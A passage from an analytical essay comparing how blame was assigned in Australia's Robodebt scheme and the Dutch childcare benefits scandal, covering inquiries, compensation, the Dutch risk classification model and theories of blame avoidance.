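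In 2020, the government settled a first class action in a deal worth about A$1.2 billion, including A$112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence that had not been considered in the settlement, and the victims' lawyers successfully appealed. On 23 June 2026, Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach approved a further A$548.5 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

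A September 2026 law prevents the compensation from reducing anyone's benefits, and the government planned to pay it by the end of the year, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The company that funded the case has appealed against a decision that halved its A$71 million commission, Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

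### Whom ministers and officials blamed

Ministers started by blaming people on benefits. In January 2015, before Cabinet had approved the scheme, Morrison said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat" and that Australians would not put up with people cheating the system. When the wrong debts became news two years later, ministers presented the scheme as a way to recover taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it. The Royal Commission found that there was very little welfare fraud, and that the government had attacked its critics in the media instead of stopping the scheme.

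Ministers also defended the scheme by insisting that the system had not changed, and Human Services officials repeatedly described averaging as a "last resort". According to the blog theworker1891 (2023), Morrison later told the Royal Commission that he had extended a scheme of the previous Labor government. This was partly true because Human Services had matched tax data and sometimes averaged incomes before 2015, but it had not done so automatically for people who failed to answer a letter.

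After the government admitted that the debts were unlawful, Morrison blamed the departments. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) stressed that officials had conceived the scheme and said that their "advice and warranties provided to Ministers were wrong". The Labor government that took office in 2022 accused former Liberal ministers of ignoring warnings for almost five years in its 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

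None of these ministers and officials blamed the computer system. Johnson could speak of a "mutant algorithm" because he had already abandoned England's grading model. Australian ministers were still collecting the debts, and blaming the computer would have meant admitting that the debts were wrong. The government accepted that the online system worked badly, and Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to help fix it. But the government treated the trouble as a set of technical faults and kept averaging incomes. A clerk averaging incomes with a calculator would have produced the same false debts more slowly, although the name "Robodebt" suggests that a machine was at fault.

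### What the Royal Commission found

Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled". He knew from the executive minute that the scheme depended on averaging and needed a change in the law, and should have asked why the Cabinet submission said the opposite. She also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. Morrison rejected these findings.

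Stuart Robert, a later minister responsible for the scheme, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts. The Goulburn Post reports that the Royal Commission found he went "well beyond" supporting government policy and had cited "statistics which he knew could not be right". Unlike Morrison's case, which concerns what officials had told him, Robert's concerns what he told the public while the scheme was running.

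A sealed chapter named Morrison and five officials, whom Holmes referred to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. The government released it in March 2026, after investigations had ended. The findings against the officials were severe:

- Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had been knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee, and had stopped a request for legal advice in 2017 to hide the problem from the Ombudsman.
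- Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew that the Cabinet submission left out averaging and the legal obstacles, and had helped to write it.
- Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert, senior officials at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman.
- Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, had dishonestly failed to advise that averaging was unlawful because she expected that her superiors did not want to hear it.

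The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, in which people could seek a review, departments would explain in plain language how the process worked, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to audit such systems for fairness and bias. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a legal framework (Chaney, 2026). The changes to Cabinet procedure have progressed further, and departments must now state whether a proposal needs new legislation to be lawful and include any legal advice on the point.

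### What the anti-corruption commission found

The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six people. It reconsidered after its inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of them. Its deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, then led an investigation with private hearings. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published on 11 March, she found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but she cleared the other four, Morrison, Campbell, Halbert and Musolino.

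Withnell had told two officials at Social Services that the revised scheme would not use averaging, although he knew it would. But Kilgour was not satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead Cabinet, because Withnell may have come to believe that the scheme needed no new law. Wilson had withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman and then given him the false explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because the law does not allow prosecutors to use the admissions that the two had made to it.

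Kilgour placed much of the remaining blame on Malisa Golightly, a deputy head of Human Services who had since died and could not give her own account. Kilgour concluded that Golightly had put unreasonable pressure on staff in 2015, and had probably decided in 2017 that PwC should not deliver its final report, for fear that it would become public. The Royal Commission had attributed that decision to Campbell, who denied it under oath. Several things pointed to Golightly instead, including her responsibility for the contract.

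### What Morrison knew

The two inquiries agree that Morrison received an executive minute warning that the law would have to change and, a month later, a Cabinet submission saying that it would not. They disagree about how he should have interpreted the difference.

The Royal Commission considered this a complete reversal on a central point and thought any minister should have asked about it. Kilgour replied that departments often settled their disagreements while developing a proposal, so ministers treated the final submission as a guarantee from the heads of the departments. Morrison, who is not a lawyer, also had 51 proposals from his portfolio to consider. She rejected the suggestion that he had wanted to avoid legislation, because none of the officials who testified to her had heard him say so.

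The inquiries also disagree about what answer Morrison would have received to the question he did not ask. The Royal Commission thought Wilson would have told him that Human Services appeared to have given up averaging. Kilgour thought Wilson would have consulted a colleague, and that Morrison would have heard that Social Services now understood how the scheme complied with the law. Kilgour's version is less convincing, because she found that Wilson still believed at the time that averaging had been dropped. If Wilson had said so, Morrison could have asked how the scheme would still save more than A$1 billion.

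Kilgour found evidence that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, after failing to find better information. Morrison says this shows that his evidence to the Royal Commission was "not untrue". But the Royal Commission had rejected his claim that officials told him about the practice, and Kilgour explicitly left open whether they had.

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the inquiries applied different tests. The Royal Commission asked whether Morrison had met a minister's responsibility to inform Cabinet properly, which a minister can fail to do without being corrupt. Kilgour asked whether he had been personally dishonest. She agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme. She also quoted Bernard Murphy, the judge in the first class action, who said in 2021 that ministers and senior officials should have known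 averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they knew the scheme was unlawful.

### Which strategies fit

Much of what ministers did was scapegoating, but they blamed people rather than the algorithm. They blamed recipients while the scheme was running, and Morrison blamed officials after it ended. The claim that nothing had changed was a presentational strategy, and it worked for a time because outsiders could not see the 2014 legal advice.

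Morrison's defence also relied on the division of responsibility between ministers and departments, as in Hood's agency strategy. The defence succeeded before the anti-corruption commission. But that division was standard for every Cabinet submission, and there is no evidence that anyone arranged it to protect him from blame for Robodebt.

The documents suggest that officials automated the decision because they could not make the promised savings with human reviewers, rather than to avoid blame. Averaging still resembles a policy strategy, or what Weaver calls passing the buck, because an automatic rule replaced an officer's judgement.

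Leaving averaging out of the Cabinet submission fits another of Weaver's strategies, keeping a damaging choice off the agenda. To make the scheme lawful, parliament would have had to change the rules retrospectively for people who had already received their benefits, and the Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition. But Weaver's theory is mainly about politicians, and it was officials who kept the issue from Cabinet. They did not have to fear voters, though they worked for ministers who wanted savings.

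Robodebt also fits poorly with Weaver's claim that politicians care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit. Morrison advertised himself as a "welfare cop" because he expected voters to approve of taking money back from people on benefits. Weaver's theory can explain this if the public had too little sympathy for those people for their anger to threaten the government. Newspapers printed many of their stories in the summer of 2016–17, yet the Coalition, with Morrison by then prime minister, won the May 2019 election while the scheme was still running.

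## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its risk model

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal brought down a government. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, after the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay tens of thousands of euros. The tax authority used a risk classification model only to select applications for officials to check. One of the model's inputs was discriminatory, and popular accounts often blame the scandal on a racist algorithm, but officials decided what happened after an application was selected. A strict reading of the law let them take back a family's entire benefit over a small error. A separate team investigated whole groups of parents at once.

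### The benefit and the campaign against fraud

The Netherlands has paid childcare benefit since 2005. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it covers a third of childcare costs for families with high incomes and up to 96% for those with low incomes. The benefits office, a division of the tax authority, pays in advance and works out afterwards how much each family should have received. Families get the money when they need it, but they can run up debts without realising, and criminals can collect money before anyone checks.

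One gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. According to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the benefits office had concentrated more on fraud since 2011, partly because of political choices, and the "Bulgarian fraud" pushed it further in that direction. The tax authority also had to show that its new methods paid for themselves, as Amnesty notes, so it had a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not parents had cheated.

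### How a family could lose everything over €100

Suppose childcare costs a family €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 90% of this, or €10,800, and the parents must pay the other €1,200. They can prove that they paid €1,100, but they have lost the receipt for the last €100. If the benefits office accepted only the €11,900 of costs they could prove, it would reclaim 90% of the difference:

$$0.9 \times (12000 - 11900) = 90$$

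Under the all-or-nothing rule, which the office applied until late 2019, it could reclaim the full €10,800, or 120 times as much. It could also reclaim the full amount if a signature was missing from the childcare contract. Parents on low incomes lost the most because they had received the most.

Officials also used practices that did not require a computer model. For a time, the office assumed that parents it suspected of fraud who owed more than €3,000 had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments. As under Robodebt, parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, and the office often would not tell them which document it thought was missing.

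### How the model selected applications

The junior finance minister explained the model in a letter to parliament in November 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Staff had built it in 2013 from thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. For childcare benefit, the inputs included the applicant's income, age, benefit debts and number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, the type of childcare and its distance from home. The inputs also included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model gave more weight to characteristics that more clearly separated incorrect applications from correct ones.

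Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored applications between 0 and 1 before the office made its payments. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The office sent the highest-scoring new applications and changes to officials, and the number depended on how many staff were available. The office also used the model for rent benefit.

A small parental contribution often raised the risk score a lot, because officials had found more errors in such applications. But poor families pay small contributions because the benefit covers more of their costs. Officials had probably also judged many of the training examples under the all-or-nothing rule, so a trivial mistake could have made an application count as "incorrect". Staff later retrained the model on applications it had selected, along with some chosen at random.

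The officials who checked the files saw neither the score nor why a file had been selected. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. Green's concern about officials who defer to an algorithm therefore applies only loosely here, although receiving a file may have suggested to them that something was wrong with it. The minister's successor admitted in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) that a screening team could also pass scores to some reviewers and fraud teams.

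Amnesty says that selection immediately suspended a family's payments. According to the ministry, this was true only of new applicants, who sometimes waited months. Families already receiving the benefit kept the old amount while officials considered the change.

### What officials did with the files

Officials checked 26,054 childcare benefit applications that the model selected from 2014 to 2019, according to the official count *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. They stopped the benefit in 39% of cases, reduced it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. The average benefit was almost €10,000 a year before the check, and officials cut it by an average of about €4,500.

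If parents did not reply fully to a request for documents, the law required officials to send a reminder before stopping the benefit. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases in which officials stopped it, they had requested documents but sent no reminder. Some of those parents may have replied in full, but the benefits office has admitted that it sent few reminders and sometimes stopped the money on the day it sent one.

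The office later examined whether its staff had treated cases selected by the model more harshly than other cases. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), staff who had not worked on the model's selections reviewed 600 of the childcare cases it had selected and compared them with 600 that the office had picked because the benefit was high.

| What happened | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
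|---|---|---|
| Officials requested documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Officials sent a reminder after an incomplete reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Officials telephoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Officials marked the parent for further manual checks | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| The government later recognised the parent as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

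The study found no sign that officials were harsher after the model had selected a file. But the reviewers had chosen equal numbers of cases with each outcome, such as a stopped or reduced benefit, so the near-identical numbers of victims cannot show which selection method harmed a larger share of the people it selected. The reviewers also did not consider whether each decision was right. The results suggest that officials treated people badly however the files were selected, so the model still exposed parents to harm by selecting them.

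### Investigations of whole groups

In 2013 the tax authority also set up a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to find organised abuse of benefits and taxes. The team looked for intermediaries, such as childminding agencies, that it suspected of helping people cheat, and the benefits office then investigated the parents who used them. A parent could come under suspicion because of an agency's other customers. In 2017 the National Ombudsman concluded that the office had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families in one such investigation.

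The model had some connection to these investigations. In December 2021, the ministry told parliament that the benefits office had not used the model for them. It corrected this in April 2022, saying that the screening team had added the model's scores to its assessments of suspected abuse. The consultancy PwC studied this wider use in *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) and found that sharing the scores with joint investigations had not directly led the office to cut or stop benefits.

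### How many victims the model selected

No official report breaks down the victims by how the benefits office came to investigate them. The closest figure comes from the 2014–2019 count. The model selected 80,009 different people, and the government had recognised 5,439 of them as victims of the scandal. Of those victims, the model had selected 4,451 over childcare benefit and the rest over rent benefit.

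The government has recognised more than 42,000 parents as victims, so those 5,439 make up about 13%. This percentage is rough because the count leaves out 2013, for which the records are incomplete, and because the government recognised more victims after officials made the count. The percentage also doesn't show what caused the harm, since a parent the model selected in one year may have lost the benefit because of a different check in another.

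Even the total number of victims is uncertain. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) recounts a June 2026 report by the newspaper NRC that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. NRC based this on seven sources close to the assessments. If the report is right, and all 5,439 were genuine victims, the model's share of the victims would be about a quarter. Most victims were probably affected through other routes.

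### Nationality and discrimination

The data protection authority found that the benefits office had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. The office kept unneeded records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and it used nationality in the risk model and in its search for organised fraud. The regulator judged the last two uses discriminatory and fined the tax authority in December 2021.

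The model's citizenship input treated a person with Dutch and Moroccan nationality exactly like a person with only Dutch nationality. The model could still disadvantage immigrants who had become Dutch, because another input measured how long a person had held a Dutch identification number. Staff did look up second nationalities, but in the group investigations. People often confuse these uses of nationality. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, for example, writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality.

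It is hard to say how many people the model selected because of the citizenship input. Being a foreigner raised a person's risk score but was never enough by itself for selection. The input's effect shrank over the years, and staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. The people selected differed from other claimants in many respects. For example, only 23% had a partner, compared with 86% of all claimants, according to *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. The ministry concluded that most would probably have remained in the highest risk group even if one characteristic had been different. This finding limits how much of the harm the citizenship input can explain, but it doesn't justify using that input.

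### Amnesty's account and parliament's

*Xenophobic Machines* did more than any other report to make the algorithm central to accounts of the scandal. Amnesty called the model a "black box" whose users could not see how it produced a score, and argued that using citizenship as an input amounted to racial profiling. But Amnesty also described the model as "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal, and said it was not attributing all the harm to discrimination.

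Shorter accounts often omit this qualification. In his introduction, Bouwmeester refers to "an anti-fraud policy based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated about 26,000 people as frauds, which suggests that the algorithm was behind every case. The rest of his argument is about how parliament and the courts failed to restrain the government.

Parliament's inquiries support that wider explanation. The first, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), reported in December 2020 that parents had stood no chance for years, and found fault with the government, parliament and the administrative courts. In the second, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), published in February 2024, a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, concluded that members of the house had neglected their duty as lawmakers, had been slow to scrutinise the government and had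 themselves driven the harsh policy on fraud. The committee also severely criticised the model, finding that the benefits office had not corrected for bias, had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud, and had used the model in a way that stigmatised people.

The inquiries' findings explain more of the harm than Amnesty's account does, because the all-or-nothing rule also affected parents the model never selected. Amnesty's account is still needed to explain why single parents, people on low incomes and foreigners were more likely to face that rule.

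### Who blamed whom

The benefits office first blamed parents, as ministers did in Australia. When the data protection authority asked about nationality in July 2017, the tax authority replied that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. The head of the benefits office admitted in April 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete. Whether or not its writer knew the truth, the denial was a presentational strategy that hid the model instead of blaming it.

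In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, also warned her superiors in a memo that the benefits office had acted unlawfully in a group investigation and should compensate the parents. They did not act on it, and the memo became public only in 2020. A government advisory committee concluded around the same time that the office had deliberately gone beyond the limits of enforcement.

The courts had supported the all-or-nothing rule for years. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, ruled that the benefits office could reclaim a proportionate amount instead. Its president for administrative law apologised in 2021 for keeping to the strict interpretation for too long.

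Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, resigned in December 2019 over his handling of the scandal. In January 2021 Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, stepped down as Labour leader, saying he had not known that the tax authority was pursuing innocent families. Eric Wiebes, who had held Snel's post earlier, left the government as soon as the cabinet resigned. Rutte said the cabinet resigned because the whole system had failed and ministers could only take responsibility together.

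The ministers didn't need the algorithm as an excuse, and it would have been a poor one because few people knew how it worked. Amnesty published its report nine months after the cabinet fell, and the Ministry of Finance explained the model to parliament a month later. When ministers discussed the model, they stressed that staff had always made the decisions about benefits. The ministry had accepted the data protection authority's conclusions in 2020, and in 2022 it said that the benefits office should never have used the model in that form. The claim that an algorithm ruined thousands of families therefore came mainly from campaigners, journalists and some academics, who were trying to hold the government responsible for the harm.

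### Was everyone responsible, or no one?

The journalist Jesse Frederik titled a 2020 article about the scandal "Tens of thousands of victims, but no culprits" (in translation). This is partly true. Parliament passed the law, the social affairs ministry was responsible for childcare policy, the finance ministry supervised the benefits office, and judges approved its decisions. Each could blame another, as Hood's agency strategy would predict. But this division of work was older than the scandal, and there is no evidence that anyone designed it to avoid blame.

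Responsibility for the outcome was shared, but people were still responsible for their individual decisions. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule without a change in the law, so judges could have done so earlier, and the benefits office could have asked them to. Officials chose to treat a debt of €3,000 as evidence of bad faith because it saved time. Other officials put citizenship into the model, partly because they had found more errors in foreigners' applications, and kept it there after the deputy ombudsman questioned it in 2013.

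Ministers often blamed "the hardness of the system" rather than software. The phrase, which appears in the ministry's letters to parliament, put the blame on something impersonal, much as Johnson's "mutant algorithm" did. It is more accurate, though, because the rules were harsh, and the ministry also admitted that its staff had been biased against parents. The all-or-nothing rule is a better example of a policy strategy than the risk model is, because an official who reclaimed €10,800 over a missing receipt could say that the law left no choice.

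The cabinet's resignation resembles what Weaver calls circling the wagons, since the ministers took the blame together. They lost little by resigning. An election was already due that March, and Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister. His party won the most seats, and in January 2022 he formed a new government with the same three partners. This fits Miller and Reeves's finding that leaders keep more support by accepting blame, although voters were also judging Rutte's handling of the pandemic. The resignation established that the cabinet was politically responsible, but not which ministers or officials should answer for particular decisions.

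### Compensation in late 2026

Palmen, the lawyer whose warning went unheeded in 2017, is now the junior minister in charge of compensation. About 69,500 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, and officials have completed nearly all the full assessments, according to the government's progress report for the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026). Recognised victims receive at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400.

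Many are still waiting for compensation for further losses. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien completes about 300 of these claims a month, but must complete at least 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. Palmen has appointed a taskforce to speed up the work. In October the government also sent parliament a bill to clarify the deadlines and the help available to parents, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

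NRC reported that senior officials and politicians ignored repeated internal warnings about wrongly recognised victims, and that this delayed help for genuine ones. The ministry replied that it could not know how many people had been wrongly recognised without reassessing every case. It does not plan to do so, or to ask for any money back. As of December 2024, no decision had been made on whether people should receive compensation merely because the model selected them.

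On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by one victim's children, as Blik op nieuws reported in *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Eight days later, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, questioned the government about the judgment on behalf of three parties in parliament. The judgment concerns a single family, but other victims' children may now bring similar claims.
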